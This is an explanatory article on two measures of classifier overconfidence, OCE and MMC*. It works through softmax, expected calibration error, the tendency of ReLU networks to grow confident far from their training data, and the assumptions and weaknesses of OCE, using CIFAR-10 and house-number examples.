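# OCE and MMC*: measuring a classifier's confidence on out-of-distribution inputs and on its own errors

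## Confidence, calibration and the two metrics

Out-of-distribution calibration error (OCE) and MMC* are two measures of a classifier's overconfidence. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, and most classifiers also output a probability for each class. OCE evaluates these probabilities on inputs unlike the training data, while MMC* evaluates them on ordinary inputs that the classifier misclassifies. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, June 2025) introduced both names and used the measures to compare methods of improving a classifier's probabilities.

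### A ten-class classifier and a house number

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Suppose that a neural network has learned to sort them. For each photograph its last layer outputs ten real numbers, one per class, and these raw scores are the logits. A logit can be negative or very large, and the ten of them have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. In the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, the probability of class k among K classes with logits z is

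$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the K values sum to 1. Suppose the logit for "truck" is 5, the one for "automobile" is 3 and the other eight are 0. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and eight 1s, which sum to about 176.5. "Truck" gets a probability of 0.84, "automobile" gets 0.11 and each remaining class gets a little under 0.006. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, written C, which is 0.84 here. With ten classes, C cannot fall below 0.1, because ten numbers that sum to 1 cannot all be smaller than 0.1.

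Accuracy, written a, is the share of labelled test points that the network classifies correctly. If it classifies 72 of 100 test photographs correctly, a is 0.72. Accuracy depends only on which class the network predicts, so a photograph of a truck labelled "truck" counts the same at a confidence of 0.3 as at 0.99.

The test photographs in this example come from the same distribution as the training photographs, which makes them in-distribution (ID) inputs. Street View House Numbers (SVHN) is a different collection, made up of photographed digits. A picture of a 7 from SVHN is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for the CIFAR-10 network, and none of the network's ten classes is right for it. The softmax function still produces ten probabilities that sum to 1, and it can give "truck" 0.84 again. Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for inputs that keep a valid label, such as trucks photographed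 in thick fog, but OCE was designed for inputs that have no valid label, such as the house number.

Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a standard classifier's output cannot distinguish an input that fits two classes well from one that fits neither, as Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. Probabilities of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" could come from an image of an animal that resembles both, or from an image of a house number, which resembles neither.

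If the picture of the house number carries no information about which of the ten classes to choose, a sensible output depends only on how common each class is. The probability of a class before anyone looks at the input is its class prior. CIFAR-10 has equally many photographs of each class, so every prior is 1/K, or 0.1. In a medical dataset where 70% of patients are healthy, the prior of "healthy" is 0.7. A network that output the priors for the house number would assign 0.1 to each class, so its confidence would be 0.1 instead of the 0.84 in the example above.

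### Calibration and expected calibration error

A forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on 10% of them, in the example that Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, give. For a classifier the condition reads the same way: among 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

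$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where Y is the true class and Ŷ the predicted one. A classifier whose predictions at 0.8 are right only 60% of the time is overconfident at that level, and one whose predictions at 0.8 are right 95% of the time is underconfident.

This condition covers only the top class. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) call it "confidence calibration" in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, and distinguish it from a version that checks the probabilities of one particular class, even when that class is ranked last. The choice matters when there are many classes. Mackowiak and colleagues note that with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, about 990 of the probabilities for a typical picture are below 0.1%. An average over all 1,000 therefore almost entirely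 reflects those tiny values. Below, "calibration" means confidence calibration.

Nobody can check the condition exactly on a finite test set, because confidence is a continuous number and hardly any two photographs share the same value. The usual remedy is to group similar values. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins, sorts the test points into them by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

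$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here n is the number of test points, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of points in that bin that the classifier gets right, and conf(B_m) is its mean confidence over all points in the bin. The following example illustrates the calculation with invented results for 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs and three bins of equal width.

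| Confidence bin | Photographs | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.09. The network is underconfident by 0.10 in the middle bin and overconfident by 0.10 in the top bin, but ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so an ECE of 0.09 could come from underconfidence, overconfidence or both. For that reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate measure of overconfidence alongside ECE.

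The result also depends on the bins. If all 100 photographs go into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.75, the accuracy is 0.72 and ECE drops to 0.03. No prediction has changed, but the underconfidence in the middle bin now cancels half of the overconfidence in the top one. Kängsepp and colleagues find no consensus on how many bins to use or where to put them. Ten, 15 and 20 are common choices, and some researchers use bins of equal width while others put the same number of predictions in each. The paper also notes that the binned estimate is biased. One source of bias is chance combined with the use of absolute values. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at 0.8 and gets seven right, the bin shows a gap of 0.1 by chance, and the absolute value prevents a lucky bin elsewhere from cancelling it.

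Removing the bins does not help, because unbinned ECE is what Błasiok and Nakkiran describe as discontinuous: a tiny change in the predictions can change its value drastically. A classifier that gives every photograph a confidence of 0.5 and is right on half of them is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If its confidence rises by one millionth on only the photographs it gets right, all predictions at 0.500001 are right, all predictions at 0.5 are wrong, and unbinned ECE jumps to about 0.5. Binned ECE also jumps with ten equal bins, because one bin edge is exactly at 0.5, but stays close to 0 with 15. Błasiok and Nakkiran nonetheless call binned ECE the most popular calibration measure in practice, and Dey and colleagues use it for their ID tests.

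### Inputs without labels

ECE is unusable on the house numbers, however the predictions are binned, because acc(B_m) requires a correct class for every test point and none of the ten classes is correct for a house number. Counting every such prediction as wrong would set the accuracy of each bin to 0. ECE would then equal average confidence, which can be computed without bins.

Mean max confidence (MMC) is a classifier's average confidence over a stated set of inputs. Dey and colleagues credit the measure to Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), who call it "mean maximal confidence" in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Hein and colleagues trained networks on one image dataset and computed MMC on others. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, these included SVHN, the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, pictures of classrooms, and artificial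 noise. They also reported MMC on the ordinary test set, where a high value is desirable as long as most predictions are correct. An MMC value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were averaged.

The same MMC also means different things for different classifiers. An MMC of 0.5 on OOD inputs is the lowest possible for a two-class classifier, but it is five times the prior for a ten-class classifier and fifty times the prior for a hundred-class classifier. OCE accounts for this by taking the mean absolute difference, over a set of OOD inputs, between the classifier's confidence and the largest class prior. The house number classified with confidence 0.84 contributes 0.74 to that mean, since the largest prior in CIFAR-10 is 0.1. Computing OCE requires OOD inputs, which may be unlabelled, and the priors of the classes the classifier was trained on.

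### Errors among correct predictions

ID test points have labels, so ECE can be computed, but it pools right and wrong predictions within each bin. In the table's top bin, the network gets nine of the 60 photographs wrong. All 60 predictions could have a confidence of 0.95, or the nine wrong ones could have 0.70 and the 51 right ones about 0.994. In both cases the bin's mean confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.85, so ECE remains 0.09. But a rule that refers every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a human would catch all nine errors in the second case and none in the first.

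In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove a theorem about this weakness. For any test set of N points with at least one error, and for any limit on the risk from confident errors, measured on a scale they define, some assignment of confidences exceeds that limit while keeping ECE below 1/N. Each point has a weight of 1/N in ECE, so in a test set of 10,000 photographs a single error can add at most 0.0001, even at a confidence of 0.999999. They also object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, a classifier that is overconfident by 0.05 is wrong 50% of the time instead of the 45% its confidence implies. At 0.95, it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, which is twice the implied rate.

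MMC* is the classifier's mean confidence over the ID test points that it misclassifies. Computing it requires labels to identify those points. In the example, it would be the mean confidence over the 28 photographs that the network gets wrong. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) had already defined the same average under the name "overconfidence".

### Ranking, and a shared abbreviation

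Work on OOD inputs often reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a high value does not imply good calibration. With confidence as the score, the groups can be ID and OOD inputs or right and wrong predictions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses AUROC to compare right and wrong predictions, alongside ECE.

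AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged, so squaring every confidence would have no effect. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network gives every test photograph 0.99 and every house number 0.95. AUROC is then 1, and a threshold at 0.97 would separate the two kinds of picture without a mistake, but the network's OCE on the house numbers would still be 0.85. That may not matter to a user who has set such a threshold, but anyone who reads 0.95 as a probability will be badly misled.

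The abbreviation OCE has other meanings. Mackowiak and colleagues use it for "overconfidence calibration error", which concerns the error rate among a classifier's most confident predictions. A software documentation page titled *Object-level Calibration Error (OCE)* uses it for a score given to programs that locate objects in images. Both measures require labels and neither involves class priors, so their values cannot be compared with the OCE of Dey and colleagues.

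## Why accuracy does not reveal overconfidence

On labelled test photographs, accuracy depends only on whether the right class has the highest score, so a network's confidence can change greatly while its accuracy stays the same. As inputs move further from the training data, the confidence of a common kind of network tends to 1, however accurate the network is.

### Multiplying the logits

Suppose a three-class network outputs the logits (2, 1, 0) for a photograph. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67. Multiplying the logits by 5 gives (10, 5, 0), which leaves the prediction the same but raises the confidence to 0.99. Any positive multiplier preserves the order of the logits, so rescaling them never changes the network's predictions. But the confidence on this photograph approaches 1/3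 as the multiplier shrinks towards 0, and approaches 1 as it grows.

Guo and colleagues use this freedom to improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature. After training the network, they choose T using labelled data held back from training. For a 110-layer ResNet (a type of deep image classifier) trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. The network has exactly the same accuracy with and without scaling, so you cannot tell the two versions apart by accuracy alone.

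### Why training enlarges the logits

Most classification networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one training photograph, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. The table shows how the loss changes as the logits (2, 1, 0) grow or shrink.

| Multiplier | Logits | Confidence | Loss if class 1 is right | Loss if class 2 is right |
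|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| 10 | (20, 10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

If the prediction is right, larger logits always mean a smaller loss. Write s for the multiplier, z_k for the original logits, z_y for the logit of the right class and p_k for the probabilities at multiplier s. The derivative of the loss L is

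$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k - z_y$$

The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it is less than the largest logit unless all the logits are equal. When only the correct class has the largest logit, the derivative is therefore negative at every s. Once a network classifies all its training photographs correctly, it can always reduce the training loss by enlarging its logits. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason networks that can fit all their training data become overconfident.

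Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the growth really happens in a simple case. They study a linear classifier for two classes that a flat boundary can separate, trained by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps. After t steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is a fixed vector and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The direction of the weights determines the predicted classes, and this direction settles down. The length of the weight vector keeps increasing without limit, and the logits increase with it. Take a test point on the wrong side of the boundary whose logit under ŵ alone is −1. Leaving the remainder aside, its logit after t steps is −log t, and the classifier's confidence in the wrong class is t/(1 + t). That is 0.99 after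 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. The classifier is wrong about this point throughout, so its accuracy does not change.

The proof covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deep ones, but Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary image network trained on CIFAR-10. Between the 2,000th and 4,000th passes through the training data, its error on held-out photographs only fell from 8.92% to 8.9%, while the size of its last layer's weights rose from 25.9 to 27.5 and its held-out loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18. If the correctly classified photographs contributed almost nothing to that final loss, the misclassified ones had an average loss of about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the right class.

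Guo and colleagues had seen a similar divergence on CIFAR-100. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet, its cross-entropy loss on the test set got worse while its test error improved from 29% to 27%. They contrast such networks with older ones, which a 2005 study found to be well calibrated on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause, and whether more accurate models are generally better or worse calibrated is a separate empirical question.

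Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the logits from growing indefinitely. When Guo and colleagues increased it, the ResNet's calibration kept improving well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Researchers who choose weight decay by accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little for good calibration.

### Inputs that belong to no class

Accuracy is undefined on house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs does not measure a classifier's confidence on house numbers. Two classifiers can give identical probabilities for every photograph of the ten classes, while for house numbers one gives "truck" a probability of 0.84 and the other gives each class 0.1. On the house numbers, the first then has an OCE of 0.74 and the second an OCE of 0. Their accuracy, ECE and MMC* are the same, because all three depend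 only on the photographs. Their training loss is also the same, because it is a sum over photographs of the ten classes. Dey and colleagues compare several real methods that have nearly equal accuracy but very different confidence on OOD images.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network could in principle have any confidence on inputs it was not trained on. Hein and colleagues prove that for the large family of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence far from the training data is almost always close to 1. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

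When the same ReLUs are positive for a set of inputs, each unit either passes its sum on unchanged for all of them or outputs 0 for all of them, so the network computes a single affine function on that set, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Each unit's sum is 0 along a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, called polytopes, each with a different affine function. With one input feature, the polytopes are intervals, and the two outermost extend to infinity. With two, they are polygons, and some at the edge are unbounded.

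Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t, so that tx moves along a straight ray away from the origin and eventually away from all the training data. Polytopes are convex: if two points lie in one, so does the line between them. A ray that leaves a polytope therefore cannot return to it. Because there are only finitely many polytopes, the ray must enter a last one and stay there. From then on the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + b_k, where v_k is the row of the matrix that belongs to class k and b_k is a constant. If class k has the largest value of v_k · x, its probability is

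$$C(tx) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp\big(-t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + b_j - b_k\big)}$$

Every (v_k − v_j) · x is positive, so every exponential shrinks to 0 as t grows, and the confidence tends to 1. The constants b_k and b_j do not grow with t, so they do not change this limit.

In a two-class network, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. If the difference along some ray is 0.5t, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)), which is 0.62 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 10. Adding a constant can delay the increase. If the difference is 0.5t − 3, the network predicts the other class at t = 0 with a confidence of 0.95. Its confidence falls to 0.5 at t = 6, where the prediction changes, then rises to 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.999 at t = 20. The theorem describes confidence at large t, and confidence can fall before then.

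### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem holds for almost every direction x. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest value of v_k · x. These form a set of measure zero, so a direction picked at random has probability 0 of being one of them. The theorem also assumes that no two rows of the matrix are identical on any polytope, since two classes with the same row could share the probability however far the input moves in direction x. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem does not require the network to be accurate, so it applies to a network that is right 99% of the time as well as to one that does no better than chance.

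The network must also be piecewise affine. Convolutional and residual layers qualify, as do average and max pooling, but layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, does not. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained with a squared-error loss. It proves that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded everywhere, while some training sets lead to unbounded outputs in networks without one. In the paper's experiments with small networks on one-dimensional data, the plain ReLU network's output continued in a straight line outside the data, while the normalised networks' outputs levelled off. The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture. The paper also shows that normalised networks that fit the training data perfectly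 have no common bound if their weights can be chosen freely.

Dey and colleagues use vision transformers for their image benchmarks, and transformers contain layer normalisation. When the normalisation comes just before the output layer, as analysed in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), the inputs to that layer are bounded. The logits are then bounded too, so the confidence cannot tend to 1, though it can still be very high. If one of ten classes has a logit 10 above all the others, its probability is 0.9996.

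Finally, the ray must extend without limit, but the pixels of an image normally have values between 0 and 1. As Hein and colleagues say, the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. To test how far this matters in practice, they scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence in each one reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved the pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1 to make the images valid again. On each network, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. High confidence on meaningless inputs is therefore also possible within the range of real images, although images deliberately scaled in this way are not a sample of what a camera would record.

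### Decision forests

A decision tree compares input features with fixed thresholds, one at a time, until it reaches a leaf, and outputs the class proportions of the training points in that leaf. Its polytopes are boxes, and the affine function on each box is constant. All rows of the matrix are therefore zero. Because the rows are identical, the theorem does not apply, and confidence does not increase towards 1.

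Random forests can be overconfident far from the training data for a different reason. Suppose a tree separates trucks from automobiles using a feature that ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data, and the tree's last threshold is 0.8. The leaf above that threshold contains 18 trucks and two automobiles. The tree outputs 0.9 for "truck" when the feature is 0.85, and also when it is 1,000, because no threshold separates the two values. A random forest averages many trees, so its output along a ray also stops changing once the ray has passed every tree's last threshold.

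The class proportions at the edge of the data thus determine a forest's confidence outside the data. If the two classes are equally common, the leaf in the example contributes 0.4 to OCE at any distance. If it had contained 11 trucks and nine automobiles, it would contribute only 0.05. Unlike a forest, a ReLU network that was unsure at the edge of its data would still become confident further out.

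### Why a fixed temperature does not help

Temperature scaling works well on ID photographs, but it does not prevent high confidence far from the data. In the two-class example with a logit difference of 0.5t, dividing by a fixed T gives a difference of 0.5t/T, which still grows without bound as t increases.

| Temperature | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.993 | above 0.9999 |
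| 5 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 |

A temperature of 10 moves the high confidence ten times further out. For any fixed T, the logit difference still grows in proportion to t, so the confidence still tends to 1. A very large T would reduce confidence over a long stretch of the ray, but it would also push confidence on ordinary photographs towards 1/K, making the classifier badly underconfident there. Guo and colleagues choose T to suit data from the training distribution, so there is no reason to expect it to suit distant inputs too. Hein and colleagues add that rejecting low-confidence predictions cannot catch these inputs, because the classifier's confidence on them is high.

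Changing the training can reduce overconfidence but not eliminate it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on versions of those images altered to raise confidence. In the scaling experiment, this increased the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The MNIST factor is still finite, as the theorem requires.

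Other researchers change the model instead. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that receives the probability far from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that separates ID from OOD inputs, and proves that the combined confidence falls with distance. Hein and colleagues point to radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all the centres, every logit is close to 0, so every class gets a probability close to 1/K. The method of Dey and colleagues also relies on bell-shaped functions, but its probabilities approach the class priors far from the data.

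Another approach accounts for uncertainty in the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence far from the training data mainly to using a single estimate of the weights when many settings fit the data about equally well. Averaging over plausible weights in effect divides the logit difference by a number that increases with distance, which no fixed temperature can do. The averaged prediction may still be too confident. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the logit difference and its divisor both grow in proportion to distance in the common Gaussian version, so confidence levels off at a constant below 1 that need not be 1/K.

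### Realistic inputs at moderate distance

The theorem does not specify the distance at which confidence becomes high. If the logit difference along a ray is 0.005t instead of 0.5t, confidence is 0.51 at t = 10 and reaches 0.99 only at about t = 920. Real OOD images, such as house numbers, lie at moderate distances that the theorem does not cover.

Hein and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an MMC of 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on pictures of classrooms. The last two values are far above the prior of 0.1 but well below 1. Confidence does not always rise as images become less like the training data. The MNIST network had an MMC of 0.82 on handwritten letters but only 0.46 on noise, which resembles digits much less than letters do.

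In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report a tendency opposite to the one in the theorem. They evaluated image and text models on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, including distorted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predicted probabilities usually moved closer to the class frequencies in the training set. If a CIFAR-10 network's predictions on images of house numbers moved all the way to those frequencies, its OCE would be 0.

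Kang and colleagues' explanation is that an unfamiliar image matches few of the patterns the network's weights respond to, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants in the network largely determine the output. In the networks they examined, these constants produced roughly the class frequencies. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

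The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers only inputs up to a fixed length, while the theorem lets the length grow without limit. An unfamiliar image can produce a weak signal at its normal brightness, corresponding to a small slope such as 0.005, but the signal becomes strong if the image is multiplied by a large enough number. Kang and colleagues do not yet know which properties of an OOD dataset determine how closely predictions approach the class frequencies, so neither result can replace measuring confidence on the inputs in question.

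## How OCE is defined and what it assumes

OCE reduces a classifier's confidence on a set of OOD inputs to a single number. For n such inputs, Dey and colleagues define it as

$$\text{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\max_{y}\hat{P}(y \mid x_i) - \max_{y}P(y)\Big|$$

Here P̂(y | x_i) is the probability that the classifier gives class y for input x_i, so the first maximum is its confidence on that input. P(y) is the prior of class y, so the second maximum is the prior of the most common class, which is the same for every input. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network classifies four house numbers with these confidences:

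| House number | Confidence | Largest prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 1.60, so OCE is 0.40.

### Why the target is the prior

The largest prior comes into the formula through Bayes' rule. Write p(x | y) for the likelihood of the input under class y, meaning how probable such an input is among members of that class. The probability of class y after seeing the input, called the posterior, is

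$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Dey and colleagues assume that an OOD input gives no reason to favour any class, so its likelihood has the same value c under all of them. Then c cancels:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{c\,P(y)}{c\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k)} = P(y)$$

The last step holds because the priors sum to 1. In the medical dataset where 70% of patients are healthy, a scan that is equally likely for healthy and ill patients leaves the probability of "healthy" at 0.7. If the scan were three times as likely for an ill patient, the probability would fall to 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or about 0.44.

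The likelihoods of the classes can still differ greatly far from the training data. For example, two equally common classes might have one feature that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 in the first class and at 1 in the second. At a feature value of 10, both likelihoods are tiny, but the second is e^20 (about 485 million) times the first. Bayes' rule gives the second class a probability of almost exactly 1. A classifier that output this correct posterior would have an OCE of almost 0.5 on such inputs, the maximum for two equally common classes. Dey and colleagues use this pair of classes, extended to more features, in one of their simulations.

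The assumption makes more sense as a statement about where OOD inputs come from. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) treats ID and OOD inputs as coming from two separate sources, and assumes that an input from the OOD source is unrelated to the classification task and carries no information about the class. In the bell-curve example, a reading of 10 would fit this description if it came from a broken sensor, but not if it came from a working sensor measuring a rare member of the second class.

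### Equal priors

If all K classes are equally common, the largest prior and the lowest possible confidence are both 1/K, so no difference in the sum is negative and the absolute value has no effect. OCE is then a simple shift of MMC:

$$\text{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(C_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big) = \text{MMC}_{\text{OOD}} - \frac{1}{K}$$

The four house numbers have an MMC of 0.50, and subtracting 0.10 again gives an OCE of 0.40. You can convert published MMC values in the same way. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2019) uses MMC on SVHN images to evaluate networks trained on CIFAR-10, so subtracting 0.1 from its MMC values gives OCE. On any one pair of datasets with equal priors, OCE and MMC rank classifiers in the same order.

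The largest possible OCE is 1 − 1/K, which a classifier reaches if it is certain about every OOD input. The maximum depends on the number of classes, and so does the OCE for a given confidence:

| Number of classes | Largest possible OCE | OCE if every confidence is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

This limits comparison across datasets. An OCE of 0.45 is half the maximum for a ten-class problem but 90% of the maximum for a two-class problem. Dividing OCE by 1 − 1/K would give every dataset a scale from 0 to 1, but Dey and colleagues report the undivided values.

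Because OCE is an average, it does not show how confidence is spread over the inputs. If a ten-class network classifies every house number with confidence 0.5, its OCE is 0.40. If it classifies half of them with confidence 0.9 and half with 0.1, its OCE is also 0.40. A rule that refers every prediction with confidence below 0.8 to a human would refer all the house numbers in the first case but only half in the second.

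A useless classifier can also have a low OCE. If a classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every input, its OCE is 0. Its accuracy and confidence on a balanced ID test set are both 0.1, so its ECE is 0 as well. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* that random guessing can have zero calibration error, so they ask for calibration without a significant loss of accuracy. A low OCE should meet the same condition.

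### Unequal priors

Now suppose that two classes have priors of 0.9 and 0.1. Confidence in a two-class problem ranges from 0.5 to 1, so it can be above or below the largest prior. The table gives the OCE for several outputs. Its last column gives half the sum of the absolute differences between each output's class probabilities and the priors.

| Probability of common class | Probability of rare class | Confidence | OCE | Class-by-class difference |
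|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The last row has an OCE of 0 although the classifier strongly favours the rare class without any evidence for it. This can happen because the formula takes the two maxima separately, so they can belong to different classes. Dey and colleagues state a stricter aim for their own method, that every class should get its prior on an OOD input. An OCE of 0 guarantees this only if the priors are equal, in which case a confidence of 1/K requires every class to get 1/K.

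The second and third rows are also surprising for a measure of overconfidence, because a completely certain classifier has an OCE of only 0.1, while one that treats both classes as equally likely has an OCE of 0.4. In general, if the largest prior is π, the maximum OCE is the larger of 1 − π and π − 1/K. When π is well above 1/2, as in many medical and fraud datasets, the second value is usually larger, and a high OCE indicates underconfidence.

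The absolute value now matters too, because confidences can be above or below the largest prior. If that prior is 0.9, two OOD inputs with confidences of 0.8 and 1.0 have a mean confidence equal to it, but each differs from it by 0.1, so OCE is 0.1.

Computing OCE also requires choosing which priors to use. Dey and colleagues say the calculation requires the true priors. For tabular data, they sample training points according to the class frequencies in the whole dataset. For images, they assume equal priors and sample the training points to match. The choice is harder if a hospital trains a classifier on equal numbers of healthy and ill patients but uses it where 95% are healthy. The target is 0.5 if the priors come from the training data and 0.95 if they come from the patients the classifier will see.

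### Inputs that still have a right answer

Reducing OCE can make calibration worse on inputs that differ from the training data but still belong to one of the training classes, such as a blurred photograph of a truck when the training photographs are sharp. Suppose a ten-class network classifies 100 blurred photographs, each at a confidence of 0.70, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated on these images, but its OCE is 0.60. If it predicted the same classes with a confidence just above 0.10, its OCE would be almost 0, but its confidence would be about 0.60 too low.

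Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, distinguish two kinds of change:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the relation between input and label as it was. CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise or blur are an example.
- Concept shift changes that relation, usually because the images show new classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is an example, since its photographs look similar but show other things.

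House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both ways. Tian and colleagues write that calibration research focuses on covariate shift, where labels exist, while OOD detection research focuses on concept shift. OCE applies the term "calibration" to data with concept shift. Patel and colleagues count corrupted data as OOD, along with unseen classes and entirely different datasets, so whether OCE is appropriate depends on which kind of OOD data a test set contains.

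In one simulation, Dey and colleagues use OOD inputs that do have valid labels. They train a small network to tell circles from rectangles, all of the same brightness, and then treat circles and rectangles of other brightnesses as OOD. They consider their method successful because its confidence falls as the brightness changes. But a dim circle is still a circle, so if the network still recognises it, low confidence is a calibration error. They plot MMC in this experiment, and OCE would have the same problem.

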